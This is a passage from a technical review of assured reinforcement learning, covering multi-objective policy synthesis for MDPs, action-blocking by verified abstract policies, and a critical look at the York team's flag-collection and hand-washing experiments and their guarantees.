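Among deterministic policies, the front therefore has three points, and the random search found all of them. Including the less rewarding orders, the model allows 15 distinct safe pairs of values, and the search found all but one.

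### A random choice that beats policy B

Suppose the robot takes the RoomB route with probability 0.28 and the route through RoomC and RoomE with probability 0.72. Its overall values are the weighted averages:

- success: 0.28 × 0.9025 + 0.72 × 0.7806 ≈ 0.815
- reward: 0.28 × 2.85 + 0.72 × 4.50 ≈ 4.04

Policy B is safe with probability 0.8145 and earns 3.62. The mixture is very slightly safer (0.8147 before rounding) and earns 0.42 more, so it dominates policy B. Any mixture that takes the RoomB route with a probability from 0.28 to 0.53 also dominates policy B. The robot needs to choose randomly only once, in HallB when it holds only flag D. After that, it can tell which route it is on from the flags it carries.

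Policy A is also dominated once random choices are allowed. The route that takes flag D straight to the goal fails C2 by itself because its reward is exactly 2, but a mixture that includes it can satisfy C2. If the robot takes this direct route with probability 0.56 and policy C's route with probability 0.44, it succeeds with probability 0.903 and earns 3.10 on average. Policy A's values are both lower, at 0.9025 and 2.85. Of Mason's three policies, only C remains Pareto-optimal among all policies for the AMDP.

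A mixture can also earn more than policy C while still satisfying C1. Taking policy C's route with probability 0.6 and the route through RoomC, RoomE and RoomB with probability 0.4 gives a success probability of 0.750 and a reward of 4.76. The longer route succeeds with probability only 0.70, so an owner who picks the route at random before each mission would knowingly send the robot on some missions that fall short of 0.75. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the limit applies to the fleet's average or to each mission once its route is known. The mixture that beats policy B avoids this problem because both of its routes satisfy both constraints.

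Mason and colleagues call their set "approximate" because a sample may miss good policies. But even an exhaustive search would have the limitation shown by the routes above, because the algorithm considers only deterministic policies. In the York publications, "Pareto-optimal" means that no other deterministic policy the search examined is better by the abstract model's values.

### Solving for frequencies instead of policies

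Before the York team began, *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008, first presented in 2007) had described a method that includes randomised policies. It reduces the problem to a linear program, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The requirements have the form "reach target set F₁ with probability at least r₁, F₂ with probability at least r₂, and so on", and the process stays in a target once it gets there.

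The unknowns are frequencies. For each state v outside the targets and each action a, the variable y(v, a) is the expected number of times that the process takes a in v. These numbers cannot be negative, and they must balance in every such state:

Σ_a y(v, a) = α(v) + Σ_{v′, a′} T(v′, a′, v) · y(v′, a′).

The left side is the expected number of departures from v, and the right side is the probability α(v) of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals. Because the process never leaves a target, the probability of reaching a target equals the expected number of arrivals from outside, so each requirement adds one linear inequality. The method first removes the states from which no target can be reached, because the process could stay among them forever and make the expected number of visits infinite.

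A solution gives a policy directly:

π(a | v) = y(v, a) / Σ_a′ y(v, a′).

Etessami and colleagues prove that the program has a solution exactly when some policy meets all the requirements, even if policies may use memory. The policy obtained from the solution is memoryless but may be randomised. If the program has no solution, then no such policy exists, whereas a random search that finds nothing does not prove this.

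In the four-state task from the beginning, for example, suppose the owner wants a success probability of at least 0.6 and an expected cost of at most 10, where a safe attempt has a cost of 5 and a risky one 8. "Always safe" exceeds the cost limit with an expected cost of 12.5, and "always risky" has a success probability of only 0.5.

Let s and r be the expected numbers of safe and risky attempts. The system makes one first attempt, and each safe attempt leads to another with probability 0.6, so s + r = 1 + 0.6s, or r = 1 − 0.4s. Substituting this gives

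success = 0.3s + 0.5r = 0.5 + 0.1s,
cost = 5s + 8r = 8 + 1.8s.

The first requirement holds if s is at least 1, and the second if s is at most about 1.11. With s = 1, r is 0.6, and the policy takes the safe procedure with probability 1/1.6 = 0.625 at each attempt. The policy succeeds with probability 0.6 and has an expected cost of 9.8.

For flag collection, the engineer would write the AMDP with free choices instead of the 256 parameters. The seven halls and rooms have 13 options in total. To cover all the policies without listing them, the program needs 13 × 64 = 832 variables for the options, plus a few for the end of the mission.

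A linear program can also maximise one quantity while limiting others, but the complete Pareto curve may be too large to compute. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with only two targets in which the number of corner points on the curve grows faster than any power of the number of states. They therefore approximate the curve with a set of achievable points, chosen so that for every achievable point, some point in the set comes within a factor of 1 + ε of it on every objective. For a chosen ε, computing this set takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε.

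### Tracing the Pareto curve

Large linear programs are slow, and they are impractical for requirements with a time limit. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, replace them with a series of ordinary value iterations. Their method answers three kinds of question:

- Achievability: does some policy meet all the limits?
- Numerical: what is the best value of one objective, given limits on the others?
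- Pareto: what does the whole trade-off curve look like?

The method relies on the values achievable by all policies, including randomised ones, forming a convex set, which means that any point on a straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. In each round, the method assigns a weight to every objective and uses value iteration to find a deterministic policy that maximises the weighted sum. This policy gives one point on the boundary of the achievable set, and its weighted sum is an upper limit for every other policy under those weights.

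To test whether a policy can meet given limits, the method chooses weights under which the limits score higher than every point found so far. It then finds the best policy under those weights. If that policy scores lower than the limits, no policy can meet them. Otherwise, the method adds the policy's point to the collection and stops once some mixture of the collected points meets all the limits.

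The curve for flag collection shows how the weights produce the trade-offs:

1. Maximising success alone gives the direct route, with success 1 and reward 2.
2. Maximising reward alone gives the route through all the rooms, with 0.6225 and 5.74.
3. On the line between these points, a gain of 1 in the success probability trades for 9.9 units of reward. Maximising 9.9 × success + reward gives policy C, which scores 12.2, compared with 11.9 for both endpoints.
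4. With the exchange rate of the line from the direct route to policy C, no route scores higher than these two, so this line is part of the curve.
5. With the exchange rate of the line from policy C to the route through all the rooms, the route through RoomC, RoomE and RoomB scores highest and becomes a new corner.

Two more runs confirm that there are no further corners. Seven optimisations therefore describe the trade-off across all policies, whereas the York search model-checked 10,000 policies. The highest reward with a success probability of at least 0.75 is about 4.76, which the mixture with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 attains. The calculation never returns policies A and B, because some other route scores higher however reward and success probability are weighted.

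Forejt and colleagues implemented the method in PRISM. On their test problems it was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large. The number of rounds grows exponentially in the worst case but was usually small in practice. The method requires non-negative rewards, and if several rewards accumulate without a time limit, the bounds on them must be either all minimums or all maximums.

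### Why several objectives need randomisation and memory

With a single reachability or reward objective, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. With several objectives, a deterministic policy may have to overshoot one limit to meet another, and mixing policies allows a compromise. PRISM can mix deterministic policies by choosing one at random at the start and following it throughout.

In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) prove that this kind of randomisation is enough for a broad class of objectives. If every policy has a finite expected value on each of d objectives, then for any policy, some mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies has exactly the same expected values. The deterministic policies may need memory. If some expected values can be infinite, but all are well defined, mixtures can still come arbitrarily close to any policy's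 expected values.

One example is a commuter who can cycle to work or take a train that a strike often delays. The commuter wants to arrive on time with more than 90 per cent probability and to travel for less than 27 minutes on average. No deterministic policy achieves both, but choosing at random between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does. This mixture also needs memory, because the commuter has to remember how many times the train has failed to leave.

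Memory can sometimes replace randomisation. In the four-state task, a system that tries the safe procedure once and then the risky one also succeeds with probability 0.6, at an expected cost of 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.8. A system that chooses at the start between "always safe", with probability 0.4, and "always risky", with probability 0.6, has the same success probability and expected cost. All three policies make on average one safe attempt and 0.6 risky ones, so a linear program based on these frequencies represents them as the same solution.

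In other tasks a policy needs both randomness and memory. Etessami and colleagues describe an MDP in which a policy must have some chance of visiting a state P₁ infinitely often and some chance of visiting P₂ infinitely often. Once the process moves towards P₂, it can't return to P₁. When it first reaches P₁, the policy must choose at random between staying and leaving, and must remember its choice. If it made a new random choice at every visit, it would be certain to leave eventually.

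Memory is also necessary when the process can continue after reaching a target, because the best next action may depend on which targets it has already visited. Forejt and colleagues add the set of visited targets to the state, which can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ for n targets. The York model already contains this kind of memory in its 64 flag combinations. Time limits also require memory, because the policy must count the steps.

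For ARL, a random choice at the start has a practical advantage. The owner can train one agent under each of the two deterministic policies and pick one at random before each mission. Each agent then has a fixed list of blocked actions and doesn't have to learn how often to take a particular option.

### Several requirements with nested probabilities

The linear program handles any number of separate requirements, such as avoiding each of several dangers with a given probability, but not a probability requirement nested inside another. Ohlmann and colleagues extend synthesis to some of these nested formulas with a logic called Continuing PCTL (CPCTL). A CPCTL formula can require, for example, that the robot remain, with probability at least 0.9, in states from which it has at least a 0.95 chance of never being caught.

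Their algorithm is a form of value iteration that works with lower bounds on the probabilities. Every policy it returns satisfies the formula, and it finds one whenever some policy would still satisfy the formula with all the probability thresholds slightly raised. This guarantee doesn't cover requirements that a policy can only just meet. According to Ohlmann and colleagues, no earlier algorithm solved the synthesis problem for this class of formulas.

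CPCTL would not replace the other methods for flag collection. It has no operator for rewards, so it cannot express C2. It can express "the robot is never caught, with probability at least 0.75", but a robot that waits in HallA forever satisfies this constraint without reaching the goal.

### Evolutionary search for deterministic policies

Some owners will still want a deterministic policy because it is simpler to run and inspect. Restricting the choice to deterministic policies loses the convexity that makes the exact methods fast. These policies produce separate points, and a point below the line between two others can be the best choice for an owner who rules out mixtures. Policies A and B in flag collection are examples.

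In *Evolutionary-Guided Synthesis of Verified Pareto-Optimal MDP Policies*, Gerasimou, Cámara and colleagues (2022) search for such policies with a genetic algorithm. Their tool EvoPoli builds on EvoChecker, an earlier York tool that Mason recommends for ARL when random search would take too long. EvoPoli converts the MDP into a Markov chain with one parameter for each state with more than one available action, as Mason did by hand. A policy is then a list of "genes", each giving the number of the action to take in one of these states.

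The main loop is nearly the same as in ARL, but the tool generates candidates differently. Crossover exchanges genes between two good policies, and mutation changes some genes at random. A further step favours policies in thinly populated parts of the front, to avoid collecting many policies with nearly the same trade-off. A model checker evaluates every candidate, so each policy returned satisfies the constraints in the model, but the search does not guarantee a complete front.

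Gerasimou and colleagues tested EvoPoli on three versions of a remote health-care service and three of a robotic lander that digs for samples on an ocean world. The models had between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹³⁸ policies, and each search evaluated 5,000. PRISM and Storm, another model checker, could not compute a Pareto front under additional constraints, so the team removed the constraints for the comparison. EvoPoli then produced better fronts on all six models by three standard measures, one of which is the size of the region the front dominates.

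This comparison favours EvoPoli because it scores only the individual policies that each tool returns. PRISM and Storm return the corner points of the curve, and an owner who accepts choosing randomly between two corner policies can match or beat the policies that EvoPoli finds between them. The result still shows an advantage for owners who need a single deterministic policy.

An engineer can also work around the limitation on constraints in flag collection. C1 and C2 limit the same two quantities that O1 and O2 maximise, so the engineer can compute the whole curve in PRISM and ignore the part that violates C1 or C2. Search has a clearer advantage in hand-washing, because a linear program sets the policy separately for every combination of stage and mistakes and may return one that no set of thresholds can express.

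## Restricting the learner with an abstract policy

Once the owner has picked an abstract policy, the training software uses it to restrict the actions available in each concrete state. These restrictions apply during and after training, so they are part of the finished policy.

### The blocking rule

Let π̄(s̄) be the option that the chosen abstract policy selects in the abstract state s̄. Mason removes action a from the concrete state s if a can lead to any state s′ for which

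z(s′) ≠ z(s) and T̄(z(s), π̄(z(s)), z(s′)) = 0.

The agent may not take an action that has any chance of moving it into a different abstract state, unless the option selected by the abstract policy can also end there. For example, if a robot's wheels sometimes slipped, the rule would remove a step past a forbidden doorway whenever a slip could carry the robot through it. Actions that are certain to keep the agent in its current abstract state always remain available.

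Mason's example is the cell (5, 9), directly north of the robot's starting point in HallA. A step north from this cell leads into RoomA. If the abstract policy selects "go to RoomD" in HallA, the probability that this option ends in RoomA is zero, so the software removes "north" from the cell's available actions. The robot can still step to other cells of HallA, and it can still go north in the middle of the hall, where that step keeps it in HallA.

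Because the abstract policy takes the flags into account, the blocked exits change during a mission. Under policy A, which fetches flag D and then flag B, they are:

| Location | Flags held | Selected option | Blocked exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallA | none | go to RoomD | RoomA, HallB |
| RoomD | D | go to HallA | goal |
| HallA | D | go to HallB | RoomA, RoomD |
| HallB | D | go to RoomB | HallA, RoomC |
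| RoomB | B, D | go to HallB | none |
| HallB | B, D | go to HallA | RoomB, RoomC |
| HallA | B, D | go to RoomD | RoomA, HallB |
| RoomD | B, D | go to the goal | HallA |

The rule blocks all exits except one but does not force the robot to take that exit. Whether this is enough to guarantee the verified probabilities is a separate question.

Applied literally, the rule would also stop this robot at its first door. In the PRISM code, the robot gains flag D as it enters RoomD, so the abstract probability of being in RoomD without the flag is zero. The simulated robot has to enter the room before it can walk to the flag. The team must therefore have compared only locations, which fits Mason's statement that the policy restricts only which rooms the robot can enter.

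Hand-washing requires another adjustment because the abstract policy decides whether the assistant speaks, but the same stages can follow either way. For example, with or without a prompt, the user may start by making a mistake or moving on to stage 1 or 2. Every transition that is possible under one option is also possible under the other, so the formal rule would not remove any prompts. The assistant's software has to match actions to options directly. Mason and colleagues describe the restriction more loosely, as disallowing actions that are not associated with the abstract policy's options, which covers both case studies.

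### What the agent still has to learn

In flag collection, the agent still has to find each flag within its room and the hidden part of each doorway.

The second task is slow because captures are rare. At RoomB, a standard statistical test needs about 430 crossings in each of the hidden and partial views to reliably distinguish capture rates of 5 and 10 per cent. The Q-table also has separate entries for every combination of flags, so what the agent learns about a doorway while carrying flag D does not help it once it also carries flag B. The agent takes longest to learn about doorways late in a mission, because a camera often catches the robot before it reaches them.

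An unrestricted agent must learn all four guarded doorways for every combination of flags it might have when it reaches them. Under policy A, the route has only two guarded crossings, one into RoomB with flag D and one out with flags B and D. The routes under policies B and C have four each.

In the hand-washing task, the agent learns which of the 18 voices works best. In one of Mason's sample runs under policy A, the assistant has to stay silent at stage 2 until the user has made five mistakes. At the fifth, it has to prompt and can choose only the voice. In a sample run under policy C, the user makes a ninth mistake after a single prompt, and the assistant has to call the caregiver.

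### Results in flag collection

The team trained one unrestricted agent and three restricted ones in each case study, using its own reinforcement-learning library. It repeated every experiment five times and ran the final policies 10,000 times. *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) describes this as an empirical check that compares the average outcome of many runs with the verified values.

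The unrestricted agent trained for 20 million missions of 10,000 steps each, and the restricted agents for 100,000 missions. The learned values below have their standard errors in brackets:

| Abstract policy | Success, verified | Success, learned | Reward, verified | Reward, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.72 (0.0073) | – | 4.01 (0.031) |
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 (0.0012) | 2.85 | 2.85 (0.0029) |
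| B | 0.81 | 0.81 (0.0019) | 3.62 | 3.62 (0.0037) |
| C | 0.78 | 0.78 (0.0012) | 4.50 | 4.50 (0.0041) |

All three restricted agents matched their abstract policies and met both constraints. The agent under policy C also did better than the unrestricted agent on both measures, with one two-hundredth as many training missions.

The standard errors suggest that the restricted runs were consistent. If the team tested each of the five learned policies 10,000 times, chance alone would give a standard error of about 0.0013 for policy A's success rate, close to the reported 0.0012. For the unrestricted agent, chance would give 0.002, but the reported figure is 0.0073, so its five runs had evidently settled on different behaviour.

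Some of the difference in speed may come from the exploration settings. The unrestricted agent chose a random action in 80 per cent of its steps. The restricted agents started at 60 per cent, and the team reduced this to zero during training. Mason reports no such reduction for the unrestricted agent.

Mason allows that much longer training might have brought the unrestricted agent up to the required 0.75, but the average rewards of the routes suggest otherwise. With the training penalty of 1 for capture and no discounting, the best route goes through every room. It earns 5.74 − 0.38 = 5.36 on average, compared with 4.50 − 0.22 = 4.28 for policy C's route, but the robot returns with a probability of only 0.62. A perfectly trained agent would then be further from the requirement than the partly trained one. The discount factor of 0.99 per step favours shorter routes and could change this ranking,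 depending on the distances in the building.

### Results in hand-washing

The hand-washing agents also came close to their abstract policies:

| Abstract policy | Caregiver called, verified | Caregiver called, learned | Prompts, verified | Prompts, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.0004 | – | 8.31 |
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

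Mason attributes the small excess under policy C to incomplete training. All three agents stayed within the required range of 0.05 to 0.20.

The unrestricted agent almost never called the caregiver, and more training would have strengthened this behaviour. Each prompt reduces the reward by 1 and each call by 300, so an agent that always prompts receives about 500 − 8 = 492 per hand-washing, while the agent under policy C receives about 500 − 0.18 × 300 − 1.38 ≈ 445. The owner wants the caregiver to visit regularly, but these rewards discourage calls. This is a clearer case for restricting the agent than flag collection, where insufficient training partly explains the unrestricted agent's poor result.

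Restriction made learning slower here. The unrestricted agent needed one million episodes, while the published learning curves for the restricted agents run to 100 million. Mason explains that an agent forbidden to prompt in many states has few opportunities to try out voices. The restricted agents' final policies prompt about four to six times less often than the unrestricted one, which accounts for only a small part of a hundredfold difference. The rest may arise because the agent seldom reaches the states with many mistakes, where it is allowed to prompt. However, in a later experiment on the same task, Mason's restricted agents trained for only one million episodes, so the true slowdown may be less than a hundredfold.

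### Worst-case Q-learning

Mason also tested two versions of Q-learning that change how the agent values risk, without blocking any actions. The first, published by Heger in 1994, values every action by its worst possible outcome. Its update rule is

Q(s, a) ← min [ Q(s, a), r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ].

An entry falls whenever the agent experiences an outcome worse than the entry's current value, and it never rises. The table must therefore start with high values. If a camera catches the robot once in a doorway, the entry for that crossing drops to −1 and stays there, whether captures happen in 5 or 50 per cent of crossings.

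The results were the same in all five runs of each case study. The robot went straight to the goal without collecting any flags. Its success probability was 1, but its reward was also 1, which violates the constraint on reward. The hand-washing assistant called the caregiver immediately every time, which exceeds the limit of 0.20. This follows from the rule because, in the worst case, the user never makes progress, and an endless series of prompts has a discounted value of −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. Calling the caregiver at once earns 500 − 300 = 200.

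The result for flag collection is harder to explain. No camera guards flag D, so fetching it and then leaving earns 2 even in the worst case, and the algorithm should have chosen this over a reward of 1. Mason notes that the agent ignored a flag it could have collected without risk, and attributes this to how the algorithm treats an early capture. Another possible cause is that the initial table values were too low. If every entry starts at 1, for example, none can ever reach 2. Even a reward of 2 would have failed the constraint, which requires more than 2.

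### Risk-sensitive Q-learning

The second, less extreme alternative, from Mihatsch and Neuneier's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), weights good and bad surprises differently during learning. Before each update, it multiplies the difference between the new estimate and the old one by 1 − k if the difference is positive and by 1 + k if it is negative, where k lies between −1 and 1. With k = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. A positive k makes the agent avoid risk, and a negative k makes it seek risk.

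Consider a single crossing that earns 1 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05. The table entry v settles where the weighted increases and decreases balance:

(1 − k) · 0.95 · (1 − v) = (1 + k) · 0.05 · (1 + v).

For k = 0, v is the ordinary average, 0.9. It falls to 0.73 for k = 0.5, 0.36 for k = 0.8, and 0 for k = 0.9, where a 5 per cent risk of capture cancels out the whole value of the crossing.

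Mason tried 12 values of k in flag collection, with the same training settings as for the unrestricted agent:

| k | Success | Reward | Meets both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.47 | 4.37 | no |
| −0.45 | 0.58 | 4.10 | no |
| 0 | 0.72 | 4.01 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 3.93 | no |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.39–3.40 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 2.70 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 2.70 | yes |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 1 | 2.00 | no |

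Although ordinary learning failed this task, six of the 12 settings for reinforcement learning without blocking met both constraints, with no map or abstract model. The restricted agents were still somewhat better on the reported figures. Policy B's agent reached 0.81 and 3.62, compared with 0.80 and 3.40 for the middle settings, and policy A's agent reached 0.90 and 2.85, compared with 0.88 and 2.70 for k = 0.6.

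The method has two practical drawbacks. It needs about as many training missions as ordinary Q-learning, and the owner cannot tell from the requirement "at least 0.75" which k to choose. The owner has to train an agent, measure how often it returns, and try another value. Mason found no published guidelines for choosing k.

In hand-washing, the method fared worse. Three of the values of k tried, from about 0.844 to 0.879, kept the probability of calling the caregiver between 0.05 and 0.20, but the assistant still gave 7.0 to 7.8 prompts per hand-washing, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the restricted agents. At k = 0.886 the probability was 0.25, and at 0.9 the assistant called the caregiver immediately every time.

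Mason doubts that even the three acceptable results were stable. With these rewards, a fully trained agent should either always prompt or always call, except at the single value of k where both are worth the same. The intermediate probabilities probably came from table entries that were still changing when training stopped, so longer training could have removed those probabilities.

### What the comparison measures

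The restricted agents had information that the others lacked, because the engineer had put the map and the camera data into the AMDP. The search had used them to plan the route, so the agent only had to work out the details. The experiments show that correct prior knowledge can greatly reduce training and make a requirement achievable, but not that blocking uses this knowledge better than another method would.

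A more informative test would give the same knowledge to an agent without blocking any of its actions. For example, the abstract model could supply extra rewards for moving towards promising rooms. Marthi's 2007 paper, the source of the York team's AMDP definition, uses abstract models to supply such rewards. This agent might learn as quickly as a restricted one, but it would still pursue the highest reward instead of the required probability.

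Mason considered eight existing techniques for safe reinforcement learning and found only the two above applicable. The reasons for excluding some of the others are debatable. Mason rules out methods that learn from a teacher or a demonstration because they need a safe solution and neither case study starts with one. But the search for abstract policies produces such a solution within seconds.

Mason also rules out permissive schedulers, which apply model checking directly to the concrete MDP to find safe actions, because the full transition function would be unknown. That assumption is sensible for a real robot, but the team wrote the simulation and knew its probabilities. The concrete MDP for flag collection has 14,976 states, far fewer than models PRISM has handled. Checking it directly would have shown how much reward, if any, is lost by using the abstraction.

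Another problem is that the restricted agents' reported rewards must leave out the training penalty for capture. They match the abstract model, which omits the penalty. Including it would lower policy A's average reward from 2.85 to about 2.76 and policy C's from 4.50 to 4.28, and these differences are many times larger than the standard errors.

It is unclear whether the rewards of the other agents leave it out too. The unrestricted agent's 0.72 and 4.01 match a route through rooms A, B and C, and the 0.80 and 3.40 of the middle risk settings match a route through RoomA and either RoomB or RoomC. Both matches work in two ways. The robot may have fetched flag D first, with the penalty included in its reward, or it may have fetched flag D last, with the penalty left out. Either change lowers the average reward by exactly the probability of capture. (For the unrestricted agent, whose runs varied,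 the match may be a coincidence.)

If the penalty is included, the published comparison understates the rewards of the agents without blocked actions. On the same scale as the restricted agents, the middle risk settings would earn 3.60, almost the same as policy B's 3.62, and k = 0.6 would earn 2.82, compared with policy A's 2.85. The unrestricted agent would earn 4.29, still less than policy C's 4.50. In flag collection, restricting the agent would then have almost no advantage over a well-chosen risk setting except shorter training and knowing the probability in advance.

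No independent group appears to have published a replication of either experiment. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to several agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, but three of the five researchers had worked on the original method.

A 2025 framework from a different group, co-authored by Pérez of the University of Antwerp, has a similar structure. It uses a known map of rooms, each an MDP, and trains policies for moving within the rooms by reinforcement learning. A planner then chooses which policy to apply in each room so that the whole route meets a logical specification. ARL works in the reverse order, so the engineer has to estimate how well the agent will cross each doorway before the agent has learned to do so.

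## What is guaranteed, and on which conditions

The York publications use the language of guarantees for three different claims:

- The abstract policy meets the constraints in the AMDP.
- The policy that the agent has learned by the end of training meets them in the concrete MDP.
- Every policy that the agent follows during training meets them in the concrete MDP.

Model checking proves only the claim about the AMDP. PRISM examines every state of the Markov chain that the abstract policy induces, so the result is correct up to a small numerical error. For example, Policy C reaches the goal in the AMDP with probability 0.781, which exceeds the required 0.75 by far more than this error.

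The learned policy is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints only under several conditions. The agent can still violate them during training, although Mason and colleagues write that it can explore the restricted MDP "without violating any of the constraints". They warn in the same paper that suboptimal policies may not be safe, and an agent in training follows suboptimal policies nearly all the time.

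### Conditions for the learned policy

Besides an accurate and complete AMDP, Mason assumes that the agent trains for long enough to find an optimal policy.

Small inaccuracies matter when a policy only just meets a limit. On policy C's route, the robot crosses the doorway between RoomC and RoomE twice. If the camera there catches a robot in the hidden part with probability 0.09 instead of 0.07, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.95² × 0.91² ≈ 0.747, and C1 fails. The table shows how far the capture probability at one doorway can rise before each policy violates C1, if the other doorways stay as modelled:

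| Policy | Doorway | Modelled probability | Highest that meets C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | HallB – RoomB | 0.05 | 0.133 |
| B | HallB – RoomB or HallB – RoomC | 0.05 | 0.088 |
| C | HallB – RoomC | 0.05 | 0.068 |
| C | RoomC – RoomE | 0.07 | 0.088 |

Ruling out errors of this size takes many trials. Suppose the true probability of capture at RoomE's doorway is 0.07. To show that it is below 0.088, with a 5 per cent risk of a false result and an 80 per cent chance of success, an engineer would need about 1,400 test crossings, about a hundred of which would end in capture. The experiments described so far do not test the method against such errors, because the team used the same camera probabilities in the AMDP and the simulation. Mason tested deliberately wrong models separately, with an extension of ARL that corrects the AMDP.

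Leaving something out of the AMDP can be as harmful as including a wrong number. All three routes pass twice between HallA and HallB, where the AMDP has no camera. If there were one, with a capture probability of 0.05 in its hidden view, policy A would still succeed with probability 0.815, but policy B would fall to 0.735 and policy C to 0.704.

The simulated robot also passes through situations that never occur in the AMDP, such as standing in RoomD before picking up flag D. The parameter for that situation has no effect on the verified values, and the random search may set it to "go to the goal". The blocking rule would then let the robot walk to the goal with a reward of only 1, which violates C2. A trained agent would avoid this route only because it earns more by fetching the flags.

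The blocking rule also needs accurate information about where each step near a doorway can end. If the engineer doesn't know that the robot's wheels sometimes slip, the software will leave some dangerous steps available.

Finally, the agent has to converge to the behaviour that the engineer assumed when building the AMDP, which may not be the most rewarding behaviour. Suppose the robot is at the last guarded doorway, in front of the part in partial view. It gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if the camera catches it. Ignoring the distance from the doorway to the goal, crossing in partial view is worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and crossing in the hidden part is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 12-step detour to the hidden part reduces the 0.90 to just under 0.80. A perfectly trained robot would then cross in partial view, where the capture probability is twice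 the modelled one. The learned values in the York experiments match the verified ones, so the detours there must have been too short to change the robot's choice.

The hand-washing assistant can also violate a constraint by doing better than the model predicts, because the caregiver must attend at least 5 per cent of hand-washings. Under policy A, the verified probability of a call is 0.08. If the agent finds a voice that works much better than the engineer expected, the user will make fewer mistakes and the probability of a call could fall below 0.05.

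The owner can also test the learned policy without relying on the AMDP. If 7,806 of 10,000 test missions succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success probability is about 0.772 to 0.789, which is enough to establish C1. But this result applies only to the test environment, and running the tests with real robots would mean more than 2,000 captures.

### Behaviour during training

An untrained robot does not yet know which part of a doorway is hidden. The table gives the success probability of each route if the robot always crosses in the same view:

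| Policy | Guarded rooms | Hidden | Partial | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| B | B, C | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| C | C, E | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

In direct view, policy C's route succeeds with probability 0.85² × 0.79² ≈ 0.45. Even policy A's route, with only two guarded crossings, has a success probability below 0.75. A robot that is equally likely to cross in each of the three views has the success probabilities in the partial column, because the partial-view capture probability is the average of the three. Such a robot violates C1 under policies B and C.

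These figures still assume that the robot follows the planned route. The blocking rule does not force the robot to leave a room, so it could stay in HallA forever without breaking any rule and never reach the goal. The AMDP omits this possibility because each of its options either takes the robot into another room or ends in capture.

The rewards therefore have to make the robot move on. An owner who increases the penalty for capture to make the robot more careful can instead make it stop before reaching the goal. Under policy A, once the robot holds flag D, the only way to the goal is through RoomB. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward for the rest of the mission is 0.95 for flag B plus 0.9025 for the goal, minus 0.0975 times the penalty. With a penalty above 19, this total is negative, so a perfectly trained agent would stay where it is, obeying every restriction but reaching the goal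 with probability 0.

The robot can also cross a guarded doorway more often than planned. Under policy A, it may enter RoomB, leave without picking up the flag, and re-enter, because the option for HallB with only flag D is still "go to RoomB". Three such visits take six crossings, and even if all six are in the hidden part, the robot escapes capture with probability only 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735.

C1 limits the risk of each mission, not the total number of robots lost. A robot that followed policy C's route perfectly from the start would still be caught in about 22,000 of the 100,000 training missions. Owners of real robots would have to train in a simulator, and the guarantee would then also depend on the simulator's accuracy.

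In the hand-washing example, the engineer could estimate the risk during training before it starts. An untrained assistant uses voices that work less well than the best one in the AMDP, but Mason designed the simulation so that even the least appealing voice helps the user somewhat. The engineer could therefore check the same abstract policy as if prompts had no effect, which would give a cautious estimate of how often the assistant calls the caregiver during training.

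### Probabilistic bisimulation

An abstraction is faithful if its verified probabilities also hold in the concrete MDP for the behaviour that the abstract policy allows. Probabilistic bisimulation is a strict condition that ensures this. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, define it for Markov chains, which is sufficient here because a fixed policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. Divide the states into classes. The division is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy

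labels(s) = labels(t), and P(s, C) = P(t, C) for every class C,

where P(s, C) is the total probability of moving from s into class C in one step. For example, suppose one state leads to cell 1 with probability 0.4, to cell 2 with 0.5 and to capture with 0.1, while another leads to cell 1 with 0.9 and to capture with 0.1. If cells 1 and 2 belong to the same class, the two states can share a class too, because both lead to the cells' class with probability 0.9.

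Replacing each class with a single state gives a smaller chain called the quotient, which needs no weights.

Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. The proof works from the smallest parts of a formula to the largest:

1. States in the same class have the same labels, so they agree on every formula that consists of a single label. They then also agree on combinations with "not" and "and".
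2. Suppose they agree on Φ. Then the states that satisfy Φ make up whole classes. Two states in the same class move into these classes with equal probability, so they agree on P⋈p [X Φ].
3. For Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂, let xₖ(s) be the probability of satisfying the formula from s. It is 1 if Φ₂ holds in s, and 0 if neither Φ₁ nor Φ₂ holds. In the remaining states, it is 0 for k = 0, and for larger k it is the sum over all classes C of P(s, C) · xₖ₋₁(C). Every term is the same for bisimilar states, so xₖ is too.
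4. The probability of Φ₁ U Φ₂ without a time limit is the value that xₖ approaches as k grows, so bisimilar states agree on this as well.

The proof also covers nested formulas, because it handles the inner formula before the outer one. Spork and colleagues note that the result also holds for the richer logic PCTL*. If no policy has been fixed for the MDP, each action in one state must have a counterpart in the other state that reaches each class with the same probability.

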